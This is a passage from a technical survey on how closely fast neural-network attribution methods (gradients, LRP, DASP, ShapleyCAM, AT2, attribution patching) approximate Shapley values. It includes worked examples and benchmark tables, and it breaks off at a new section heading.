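Gradient methods and Shapley values can disagree completely on a function as simple as the minimum of two numbers, but how far apart they are on a trained network has to be measured. When they wrote *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) knew of no exhaustive test of how accurately the fast methods approximate Shapley values in deep networks. Later studies have only partly filled this gap, mainly because the correct values are hard to obtain.

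### Finding values to compare with

Computing exact Shapley values by brute force works only up to about 20 to 25 features. For larger inputs, most studies run a sampling estimator for a long time and treat its estimates as the true values.

This reference has its own error. If that error is independent of the method under test, the measured mean squared error is the method's true error plus the variance of the reference. With a reference variance of 0.5, a perfect method scores 0.5 and a method with a true error of 0.1 scores 0.6, so the two look almost equally good.

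Repeating the sampling gives an estimate of its error. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), which proposes a method called DAG-SHAP, computes every attribution twice, with 200 sampled orders each time, and uses the mean absolute difference between the two runs as the estimate. DAG-SHAP remains closest to the benchmark after a correction for this error. The correction is rough because two noisy runs typically differ by about 1.4 times the error of one. Squared errors are easier to correct, since half the average squared difference between two runs estimates the variance of a single run.

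Other studies use a rival estimator as the reference. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) reports its method's running time and the Pearson correlation between its scores and those of Kernel SHAP. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It can't show which method is more accurate, and it would be 1 even if every SIM-Shapley score were twice the Kernel SHAP score.

### Measures of agreement

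Even when the reference is the exact Shapley values, how close an attribution appears depends on the measure. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error per feature. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the features, and runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Top-k overlap counts the features that are among the k most important in both the attribution and the reference.

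Suppose six features have Shapley values of 10, 6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The table compares three imperfect sets of scores on each measure.

| Scores | RMSE | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 |
| 10, 6, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 2 of 2 |
| 10, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 2.3 | 0.94 | 1 of 2 |

Doubling every score leaves the ranking perfect but makes the error large. Shuffling the scores of the four features that hardly matter lowers the rank correlation but barely changes the error. In an image with hundreds of irrelevant pixels, the order of those pixels can determine the rank correlation. The scores in the last row have a high rank correlation although they leave out nearly all of the second most important feature's contribution.

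### Averaging over coalitions inside the network

Ancona and colleagues compared several fast methods with their own estimator, DASP. Because every coalition size has the same total weight, a feature's Shapley value is its expected contribution to a random coalition of k other features, averaged over all k from 0 to d − 1. Instead of sampling coalitions of size k, DASP summarises all of them by means and variances and passes these through the network:

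- In the first layer, each neuron adds up the contributions of the k features that are present. If the n possible contributions have mean μ and variance σ², the sum of k random ones has mean kμ and variance kσ²·(n − k)/(n − 1). DASP treats the sum as normally distributed.
- Each later layer turns the means and variances of its inputs into those of its outputs. A weighted sum multiplies means by the weights and variances by the squared weights. Standard formulas cover ReLU and the maximum.
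- At the output, DASP subtracts the mean without feature i from the mean with it. Averaging this difference over the coalition sizes gives the estimate for feature i.

The variance matters at the nonlinear steps, and Integrated Gradients leaves it out. Suppose two features contribute +1 and −1 to a ReLU, and a random coalition contains exactly one of them. The ReLU then outputs 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Applying the ReLU to the average input instead gives ReLU(0) = 0. DASP uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, for which the average output of the ReLU is about 0.4.

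DASP has a bias that extra computation does not remove. The sums are not exactly normal, and the method treats the neurons in a layer as independent although they share the same inputs.

Ancona and colleagues tested it on three networks, always with a baseline of zero.

| Data | Features | Network | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | Fully connected | Exact, from 262,144 runs for each of 100 inputs |
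| DNA sequences | 200 | Two convolutional layers and one dense layer | About 800,000 sampling iterations for each of 50 inputs |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | About 6 million runs for 50 images |

The paper plots RMSE and rank correlation against the number of network runs, without tables of figures. On all three networks, DASP came closer to the reference than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and ablation of one feature at a time. Sampling came closer than DASP only after many more runs. The comparison did not include gradient × input.

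On the DNA data, the best backpropagation-based method was a version of DeepLIFT that used the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer. The benchmark's creators had recommended this combination, so choosing rules to suit the network seems to help.

On the digits, Kernel SHAP did worse than simple sampling. Too few coalitions is a more likely cause than the linear model that Ancona and colleagues suspect, because Kernel SHAP converges to the Shapley values even for highly nonlinear models. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem with 280 features and solved it by pairing the coalitions.

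DASP is fast only compared with sampling. It needs a separate calculation for each feature and each coalition size, and passing means and variances through a network takes about twice the computation of an ordinary run. For 784 pixels, DASP needs the equivalent of at least 1,568 evaluations even with a single coalition size, compared with 100 to 250 for Integrated Gradients with 50 points. The experiments therefore show that the backpropagation methods were inaccurate, but not that a method using as little computation could be more accurate.

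### Two synthetic functions

Feng and colleagues directly measured the gap between Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values. They drew features at random between −1 and 2, computed the output of a known function, added noise and trained ReLU networks on 10,000 of these examples. They then explained 100 random points, using a baseline with every feature set to 0.5.

One of their functions adds up five separate curves:

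max(0, x₁) + x₂³ + exp(−2x₃) + 1/(1 + |x₄|) + √|x₅|

The two methods agree exactly on this function, so any gap between them on the network comes from the network's imperfect fit to the function. Feng and colleagues judged that the gaps were not substantial. The gaps were similar in size for x₁, x₂ and x₃, smaller for x₅ and much smaller for x₄.

The other function includes interactions:

x₁ + … + x₈ + x₁·x₂ + 0.5·x₃·x₄² + 2·max(x₅, x₆) + 1.5·|x₇ + x₈|

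Here the methods differ for most features even on the true function, and the gaps on the trained network were not much larger. Feng and colleagues concluded that the differences are "not excessively big".

This conclusion rests on two synthetic functions, and the results are histograms of the raw differences, which don't show how large each difference is relative to the attribution. We can calculate some of the gaps for the true function ourselves. The term with x₃ and x₄ produces a gap of at most 0.28 for either feature across the range, which is small compared with the 1.5 that each can contribute through its linear term.

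For x₅, the maximum produces an average gap of 0.25 between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values at random points, but the gap can reach 1.5. At x₅ = 2 and x₆ = 1.99, Integrated Gradients gives x₅ a total of 4.5 and x₆ about 1.5, while the Shapley values are about 3 each. That difference could easily matter to a user who explains only one prediction, even if a histogram of 100 points looks reassuring.

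### Exact values from network verification

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, made it possible to compute exact Shapley values for somewhat larger inputs. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, uses techniques from neural network verification, which proves what outputs a network can produce over a whole range of inputs. The algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value and then narrows the gap.

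In the running example, x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (1, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), adding x₁ raises the output by 1 + x₂². If we let x₂ be anywhere from 0 to 2, this contribution lies between 1 and 5, and so does the Shapley value of x₁. If we then split the coalitions into those without x₂ and those with it, the contributions are exactly 1 and 5. Each group has a weight of 1/2, so the Shapley value is 3.

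With more features, each group of coalitions fixes some features as present and some as absent, and leaves the rest undecided. If a group fixes s features, r of them as present, its total weight in the Shapley formula is

1 / [ (s + 1) · C(s, r) ]

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. VeriSHAP multiplies each group's bounds by its weight, adds up the results, and splits the groups responsible for most of the remaining uncertainty. A group needs no further splitting once its bounds coincide. On a linear model this happens immediately, and in a ReLU network it can happen wherever a group lies within one linear region. In the worst case, the number of groups still grows exponentially.

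The table gives median times over 10 inputs for networks on tabular data, with 100 background rows. Brute force means ExactSHAP, the routine in the SHAP software that evaluates every coalition. The last column gives the time until every bound extended no more than 10% of the model output on either side of its midpoint.

| Features | Brute force | VeriSHAP, exact | VeriSHAP, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
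| 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| 20 | 9 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| 25 | Out of memory | 316 s | 81 s |
| 30 | Out of memory | Not completed | 49 s |
| 60 | Out of memory | Not completed | 13 s |

The number of features does not reliably predict the difficulty. VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, but it found exact values in 34 seconds for a digit image divided into 64 squares, which has more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. The algorithm detected that the output stayed constant across many of these coalitions, probably because much of a digit image is black, so switching a black square from a baseline of zero to its actual value changes nothing. The networks were also small. Those for the tabular data mostly had one to three layers of at most 64 neurons.

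Boetius and colleagues checked common estimators against exact Shapley values computed by VeriSHAP. On three datasets with 22, 23 and 25 features, they gave Kernel SHAP and TreeMSR, a newer estimator that fits a tree model, more and more samples until the graphics card ran out of memory. Neither became as accurate as VeriSHAP. A single run of either estimator was much faster than VeriSHAP, but it doesn't show how large the error is. Repeating Kernel SHAP 100 times to measure the spread of its estimates took 346, 123 and 351 seconds on the three datasets, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25, 133 and 316 seconds.

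They also found that LeverageSHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as earlier tests on smaller problems had suggested. TreeMSR's accuracy varied greatly from one network to another, which earlier results on tree models had not shown. An estimator's accuracy on trees, where exact values are easy to compute, may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on neural networks.

All the estimators in these tests rely on sampling. Boetius and colleagues did not test gradient methods or learned explainers such as FastSHAP, but their code is public, so others could compare Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values on the same networks.

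### Unit tests with known answers

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, so they don't need a long sampling run. The table shows the mean squared error of five methods on some of these networks. "Shapley sampling" averages over random orders.

| Behaviour | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | Kernel SHAP |
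|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |
| Output depends on a feature being zero | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.355 |

For interactions and cancellations, the correct answers in this benchmark come from ablating the features in one fixed order. The benchmark's correct answers are not Shapley values, so the results do not show that gradient methods beat Shapley values on interactions.

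Suppose a feature x = 1 has a weight of 1 when a switch is off and 3 when it is on. With the switch on and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 3. The benchmark gives all 3 units to x and none to the switch. The Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for the switch, because x alone would have produced only 1. Shapley sampling therefore scores lower on this benchmark even when it estimates the Shapley values accurately.

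We can still use the table to work out how far apart the two families are. Integrated Gradients matches the benchmark's answers on the interaction test, so its mean squared distance from the sampled Shapley values must be about 0.073. On the AND test that distance is about 0.010. Kernel SHAP is much further from the sampled Shapley values on the AND test, at 0.24 or more, although it is supposed to estimate the same quantity. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its linear model, but too few samples again seems the better explanation. A method that takes little compute and has a small bias can thus be closer to the Shapley values than a Shapley estimator that uses far too few samples.

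In the cancellation test, feature y cancels the effect of feature x. If x would add 2 to the output on its own, the Shapley values are 1 for x and −1 for y. Gradient methods give both features zero because the neuron that combines them stays inactive from the baseline to the input. This problem was milder in trained networks, where the error was 0.060 for Integrated Gradients and 0.068 for Shapley sampling. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over several neurons. The similar errors do not prove that the two methods agreed, because equally large errors can be in different directions.

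The software implementation can matter more than any of these factors. On a test where some features had no effect on the predicted class, the Captum library's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applies to the final probabilities. DeepLIFT's creators recommended applying it to the class scores used to compute those probabilities, and doing so reduced the error to zero.

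### Where the cheap scores hold up

Attributions that take little compute match Shapley values most reliably when the model is nearly linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and one-at-a-time ablation all give exact Shapley values on a linear model with a baseline of zero. Trained networks can come close to this. On networks that Lee and colleagues trained to compute a weighted sum, the errors were 0.006 for gradient × input, 0.003 for Integrated Gradients and 0.001 for Shapley sampling. In their 2017 comparison, Ancona and colleagues found all the methods equivalent on a very shallow network that classified film reviews. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) lists independent features and roughly linear behaviour between baseline and input among the assumptions of GradientSHAP.

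The baselines also have to match, even for a linear model. With a weight of 3, a value of 5 and a background average of 4, the Shapley value is 3, while gradient × input gives 15. Integrated Gradients gives 3 if its baseline is that average.

Gradient-based scores stay closer to Shapley values when interactions are weak or smooth. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, the methods differ far less on the term 0.5·x₃·x₄² than on the maximum, because the maximum has a kink. Kinks also make gradient scores unstable. Using networks trained to have abrupt changes in gradient, Lee and colleagues measured how much the scores moved when the input changed slightly. The figure was 97 for gradient × input, about 18 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and 1 for Shapley sampling.

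Agreement among the fast methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, is weak evidence that they are accurate. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* also reports only minor differences between DeepSHAP and expected gradients in its main example. These methods all use average slopes, so they can share the same errors. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that every gradient method poorly predicted the sign of a feature's effect. The test used ablation, not Shapley values, but it suggests that good results on small networks may not carry over to large ones.

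Gradient-based attributions fail most clearly to match Shapley values on text. Lee and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the attribution went to that word. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, Shapley sampling gave the word 67% of the attribution and Integrated Gradients gave it 4%. One likely reason is that Integrated Gradients uses points on a straight line between two tokens, and these points do not correspond to any real token. Kernel SHAP gave the word only 14%, so using a Shapley-based method did not guarantee a good result. Shapley sampling took roughly ten times as long as the other methods, and Lee and colleagues ran it on 100 prompts instead of 1,000.

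## Adjusting a cheap attribution method to match a costly one

Gradient-based scores can be far from Shapley values, but their errors often follow a pattern. For example, gradient × input doubles the contribution of a squared feature. If a pattern holds across inputs, we can measure it on a few inputs and correct the scores for the rest. Each new explanation would still take only one or a few backward passes.

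### Fitting a correction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the target explanation, including its model output, baseline and value function.
2. List the settings of the fast method that we can change. LRP has parameters for each layer, and Integrated Gradients has a baseline and a path. In a transformer, each attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate attention weights, and a method that uses these weights can count some heads more than others.
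3. Compute the target explanation for a small sample of inputs.
4. Find the settings that bring the fast scores closest to the target on this sample.
5. Compare the two on held-out inputs, which played no part in the fit.

In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂² with a baseline of zero, gradient × input gives (5, 8) at (1, 2), while the Shapley values are (3, 2). Suppose we correct the gradient × input scores, g₁ and g₂, by replacing each with a weighted sum of the two. This correction has four weights, and one input can't determine them. For example, multiplying g₁ by 0.6 and g₂ by 0.25 gives the Shapley values at (1, 2), but at (1, 1) the same factors turn scores of (2, 2) into (1.2, 0.5), while the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5).

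Fitting both inputs together leaves only one solution:

(g₁ − g₂/4, g₂/4)

At the held-out input (2, 3), the correction changes the old scores of (20, 36) to (11, 9), which are exactly the Shapley values. The correction is also exact at every other input. The joint effect of the two features is x₁·x₂², and each feature should get half of it. Since g₂ is twice the joint effect, a quarter of g₂ gives x₂ its half. g₁ contains the whole joint effect, so subtracting a quarter of g₂ from it leaves the correct share for x₁.

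The factor of a quarter is right only when x₂ is squared in the formula. For a model x₁ + x₁·x₂ⁿ, g₂ is n times the joint effect, so the right factor is 1/(2n). The correction therefore fails on the model x₁·x₂, where n is 1. At (1, 2), it changes the attributions from (2, 2) to (1.5, 0.5), while the Shapley values are (1, 1).

The total is still correct because the corrected scores always sum to g₁, which equals the output of any model proportional to x₁. Passing a completeness check on the new model therefore does not show that the correction transfers to it.

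We can also fit Integrated Gradients to the target. One way is to change the path so that x₂ has covered a fraction √t of its distance when x₁ has covered a fraction t. x₂² then grows at a steady rate, as it would on a straight path if the dataset recorded the area of the square plot instead of its side. Another way is to move the baseline to (0, 0.73), where the model's output is still zero. The table compares these adjustments with the Shapley values for a zero baseline.

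| Method | Fitted input (1, 2) | Same model at (1, 4) | x₁·x₂ at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (3, 2) | (9, 8) | (1, 1) |
| Corrected gradient × input | (3, 2) | (9, 8) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients, new path | (3, 2) | (9, 8) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| Integrated Gradients, new baseline | (3, 2) | (7.5, 9.5) | (1.37, 0.63) |

Every pair of attributions sums to the correct total. Testing a single held-out input is enough to show that the fitted baseline fails, and at (1, 4) it even reverses the ranking. The other two adjustments fail only when the model changes, so anyone who retrains a model has to repeat the test.

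A large network can behave like the first model on some inputs and like the second on others, so the held-out sample has to resemble the inputs users will want to explain. If we find no large error on 100 random held-out inputs, we can be about 95% confident that large errors affect at most 3% of similar inputs. With 20 features and 25 sampled orders, computing the target for those 100 inputs takes 50,100 model runs.

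### Why one LRP parameter does not fit every input

LRP seems a natural candidate for fitting because it has many parameters, but a single ReLU neuron illustrates the difficulty. If two inputs contribute +6 and −2 to the neuron, its output is 4 and the Shapley values are 5 and −1. The gamma rule, which favours positive weights, gives exactly these values when γ is 2/3.

If the contributions change to +6 and −4, the output is 2 and the Shapley values are 4 and −2. With γ still at 2/3, the rule gives 3.33 and −1.33. Matching the Shapley values would require γ = 1/3. In general, for contributions a and −b with a larger than b, a match requires γ = 1 − b/a. The right parameter therefore changes from one input to the next, while LRP normally uses the same one for a whole layer. The alpha-beta rule has the same problem, since the first case needs β = 1/4 and the second needs β = 1. Fitting can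 find a good compromise for typical inputs, but it can't make either rule exact for every input.

Checking the sum of the scores again does not detect a poor match with Shapley values. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) points out that LRP without bias terms preserves the total from layer to layer, so it has the same conservation property as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. This holds for any γ, provided the denominators are not zero.

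A search of preprints found no study that fits LRP's parameters directly to Shapley values. The closest match, *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, derives its propagation formula from the Shapley values of single neurons, without any fitting. The formula also needs a starting Shapley value at the output layer. Computing this value requires sampling for most output functions, but linear outputs, with or without a ReLU, have a direct formula.

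*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) compares LRP rules, one of which approximates Shapley values. The others gave less detailed attributions that were harder to interpret. The choice of rule therefore matters, but the comparison doesn't show how closely a tuned rule could match Shapley values.

### What searches over LRP settings optimise

Researchers have searched for good LRP settings, but for purposes other than matching a slower method. Early choices relied partly on how the heatmaps looked. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for the alpha-beta rule, partly because they produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps".

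In 2023, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, replaced visual judgement with measurements. They treated γ in each layer as a setting to search over and used five kinds of criteria:

- Faithfulness: whether masking the pixels with high scores changes the output.
- Robustness: whether the scores stay similar when the input changes slightly.
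- Localisation: whether the scores fall on the object in the image.
- Complexity: whether a few pixels receive most of the score.
- Randomisation: whether the scores change when the explanation is for a random other class.

None of these measures agreement with Shapley values, and Pahde and colleagues note that some of them conflict with one another.

They also rewrite the network before explaining it. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts a layer's values. In a trained network this is a fixed linear step, so the neighbouring layer can absorb it without changing any prediction. But LRP scores can change, because they depend on how the network computes its output. Settings fitted to one form of the network may therefore not suit another, so it makes sense to settle the form before fitting LRP to a target.

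*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for settings. The algorithm draws candidates at random, scores them, and then draws the next candidates from a distribution shifted towards the best ones. It doesn't need the gradient of the score. The search uses one rule throughout VGG16, an image classifier, but lets that rule's parameter differ between layers. Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings on 64 images for faithfulness, sparseness or stability, and then evaluated them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

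| Measure | LRP with ε = 0 | Tuned epsilon rule | Tuned alpha-beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.086 | 0.058 | 1.46 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

The alpha-beta rule improved on all three measures. But Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, so the reported faithfulness of 1.46 is hard to interpret. The tuned epsilon rule scored lower on faithfulness than the same rule with ε = 0, so the search did not find the best setting for that measure.

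In tests on three image networks, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* found that attributions became less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. For one transformer, a γ of 10 was too low and 1,000 was suitable, so values that are reasonable for one network may be far off for another.

Tuning for faithfulness can move scores away from Shapley values. The faithfulness correlation is computed by masking sets of features and correlating the drops in output with the sums of the masked features' scores. In the running example, masking x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output by 5, 4 and 5. The attribution (5, 0) gives sums of 5, 0 and 5, which correlate perfectly with these drops. The Shapley values give sums of 3, 2 and 5, for a correlation of 0.76. A search that maximised this measure would therefore choose (5, 0) over the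 Shapley values, even though (5, 0) gives x₂ a score of zero and masking x₂ alone lowers the output by 4.

### Corrections derived from theory

A correction can also come from a formula, which avoids computing target explanations for a sample. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, so Hᵢⱼ measures how fast the gradient for feature i changes as feature j changes. With a zero baseline, the second-order correction is

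φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ − ½ · xᵢ · Σⱼ Hᵢⱼxⱼ

This gives exact baseline Shapley values for any quadratic function, meaning a sum of constants, single features, squares and products of two features. For a product x₁·x₂, gradient × input gives each feature the whole product, and the second term subtracts half of it. For a square x₁², gradient × input gives 2x₁², and the second term reduces this to x₁².

The formula fails on cubic functions, including the running example. At (1, 2), multiplying the Hessian by the input gives (8, 8). Multiplying that elementwise by the input and halving gives (4, 8). Subtracting this from the gradient × input scores, (5, 8), leaves (1, 0), while the Shapley values are (3, 2). The correction removes all the credit for the cubic term x₁·x₂². If the exponents in a term sum to n, the correction multiplies that term's gradient × input scores by (3 − n)/2. This factor is correctly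 1 for single features and 1/2 for quadratic terms, but it is 0 for cubic terms and negative for higher ones.

On quadratic functions, multiplying the input by a single gradient, taken at the midpoint between baseline and input, gives the same answer. In the running example this gives (2, 2), which is closer to the Shapley values than (1, 0) and takes less computation. However, it runs the model on an intermediate input that may be unrealistic.

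Neither formula accounts for abrupt changes in slope. A ReLU network is linear between these changes, so the second derivatives of its class scores are zero almost everywhere and the second-order correction usually has no effect. In the saturated example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, x still gets an attribution of zero.

### ShapleyCAM

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same second-order formula and applies it to class activation maps, which are heatmaps computed from a late layer of an image network. Each position in that layer corresponds to a region of the image. The players are these positions, of which there are often only 49, and a position is removed by setting all its values to zero.

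GradCAM, the best-known method of this type, weights each channel of the layer by its average gradient and adds up the channels. Cai shows that multiplying the gradient at each position by the value there would give exact Shapley values if the rest of the network were linear. ShapleyCAM replaces the gradient with the second-order version, which requires only the product of the Hessian and the layer's values. One extra backward pass provides this product. ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes to explain all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, while GradCAM took 30 minutes and ScoreCAM, which runs the network separately for every channel, took more than 32 hours.

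The main results use ADCC, a score that combines how well the network keeps its confidence when given only the highlighted region, how consistent the heatmap is, and how small the highlighted region is.

| Network | Random heatmap | GradCAM | ShapleyCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.36 | 77.10 | 77.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.77 | 78.64 | 78.77 |
| VGG-16 | 46.40 | 78.14 | 78.25 |
| Swin-L, a transformer | 46.99 | 74.81 | 74.89 |

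The gains are consistent but very small, probably because of the test's design. In the two ResNets, only an averaging step and a linear layer lie between the chosen layer and the class scores, so the scores have no curvature to correct. The curvature comes from Cai's payoff, which adds the logarithm of the class's probability to its score. Cai added the logarithm because the score alone sometimes made the heatmap highlight other objects. The logarithm alone also fails, because its gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident.

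None of the study's measures compare ShapleyCAM with Shapley values. The method averages its weights over positions and sets negative results to zero, so its heatmaps generally don't satisfy completeness even when the second-order formula is exact. Cai warns that the measures can be misleading, because a fake method that weights nearly every pixel equally can get almost perfect results on several of them.

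Results were much worse at an earlier layer of the transformers, where most of the methods, including ShapleyCAM, did no better than random heatmaps. Cai suggests that polynomials may approximate attention poorly.

### Weighting attention heads

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, the most complete example of the five-step procedure. AT2 estimates how much each part of a language model's prompt influenced a particular answer. These parts, called sources, can be tokens or whole sentences.

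The target is the effect of removing sources. For a given answer, the compute-heavy method randomly removes about half of the sources, measures how the answer's probability changes, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model whose coefficients are the attributions. These are not Shapley values, because nearly all the coalitions (the sets of sources that remain) contain about half the sources, whereas Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight.

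AT2 predicts the same effects from attention weights, which the model has already computed while writing the answer. The score of source s is

score(s) = Σ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is the adjustable weight of that head. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the method fits 1,024 numbers.

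Different attention heads attend to very different words. In one example, the model has to find a kicker's shortest field goal from a description of a football game. One head attends strongly to the three field-goal distances, 27, 21 and 25, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful signals with the irrelevant ones.

To fit the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 random ablations of each of 2,000 training examples, which took about 64,000 forward passes. They started with equal weights for all heads and adjusted them to increase the correlation between predicted and measured effects, with probabilities converted to log-odds. Correlation ignores scale, so the resulting scores show relative influence and do not satisfy completeness.

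They tested the method on two tasks. In context attribution, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles or answered questions about documents, and the sources were parts of those texts. In thought attribution, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B reasoned before answering, and the sources included parts of its written reasoning. They used 400 held-out examples from each of the six datasets. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over random ablations.

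AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example using many ablations. It consistently beat a gradient-based score and the plain average of attention weights, which worked badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

The weights transferred well between tasks. Training them on a general collection of instructions gave similar results to training them on the task itself, and weights fitted to single tokens also worked for sentences. The weights do not transfer between models in any obvious way. The important heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly through the other two models, so each model needs its own fit.

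Once fitted, AT2 takes less than half the time of a forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass. That time includes recomputing the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention do not store. Fitting each example separately needs at least 32 forward passes per example for similar accuracy. Training AT2 takes 64,000 passes, so it uses less computation in total after about 2,000 explanations, or after 250 if the alternative uses 256 ablations per explanation.

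Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. They tested questions that require facts from two passages mixed in with several distracting ones, keeping only the highest-scoring passages and asking the model again. Its answers improved more than when they chose passages using 32 ablations per question.

The method has limits that more training examples would not remove. A weighted sum of attention weights can't represent interactions between sources, such as two sentences that matter only together. Attention also reflects likely alternatives to the word the model outputs. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although the answer contains only one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that greater accuracy may require more features, which could take more computation. A separate explainer network can represent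 such effects more flexibly, but it has far more parameters to train.

### Attribution patching

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face a similar problem. Activation patching, a form of ablation, replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its value on a different prompt and measures the change in the model's output. This takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes with a single backward pass, by multiplying each component's gradient by the difference between its values on the two prompts. It is gradient × input applied inside the network, with the values from the second prompt as the baseline.

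*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) checked these estimates for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were about twice as large as those effects. For one connection with an unusually high score, the effect grew more slowly as the value moved towards the other prompt, so the initial slope overstated the total. Halving every estimate would correct the average size, but the estimates would still explain only 27% of the variation.

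*AtP* (2024) finds two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a token has attention scores of 10 and 0 for two other tokens, so nearly all its attention goes to the first. If patching lowers the 10 to 0, the attention weight on the first falls from almost 1 to 0.5. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.00045, because the softmax function is nearly flat at the original scores.

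The second is cancellation. A component might raise the output by 10 through one route and lower it by 7 through another, for a net effect of 3. If the gradient estimates the first effect correctly but the second as −10, the estimates cancel and the component appears to have no effect.

A modified method, AtP*, addresses each problem separately. When it patches the queries or keys that determine attention, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. It also randomly leaves out parts of the gradient during the backward pass, so that opposite effects don't always cancel. The original method outperformed the other approximations in the study, and AtP* improved on it.

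The study also proposes a check that would suit other fast attribution methods. The user sets aside the components with high estimated effects and runs exact patching on random groups of the rest. If these groups have little effect, the results put a statistical limit on the size of any effect the estimates missed. This takes far fewer runs than patching every component individually.

Newer models still need such checks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots. For GR00T N1.7, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with activation patching. For π0.5, it predicted the largest positive effect for instruction changes involving direction, but the measured effect was negative. It also increasingly underestimated other effects in the later layers.

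Other repairs replace the gradient with LRP coefficients or add a second-order term, as *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) does. A second-order term suits ablation better than Shapley values, because ablation changes only one feature at a time. In the running example, x₂ has a gradient × input score of 8. The correction subtracts half the second derivative with respect to x₂ times x₂², which is 4, leaving exactly the ablation drop of 4. x₁ needs no correction. For the Shapley values of the same function, the second-order formula gave (1, 0) instead of (3, 2).

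The latest approach, Guided-AP, returns to fitting. It measures a few components exactly, learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from them, and corrects the remaining estimates for the same prompt or for others. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes it as complementary to its own approach. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether reusing errors this way still improves accuracy after counting the computation spent on exact measurements, fitting and verification. That is a fair standard for any tuned method, because the same computation could have gone into more exact measurements. The study also cautions that accurate estimates for separate components do not guarantee accurate predictions when several change together. Shapley values depend on such joint changes, so a correction fitted to single ablations may not bring the scores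 any closer to Shapley values.

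## Training a model to predict Shapley values

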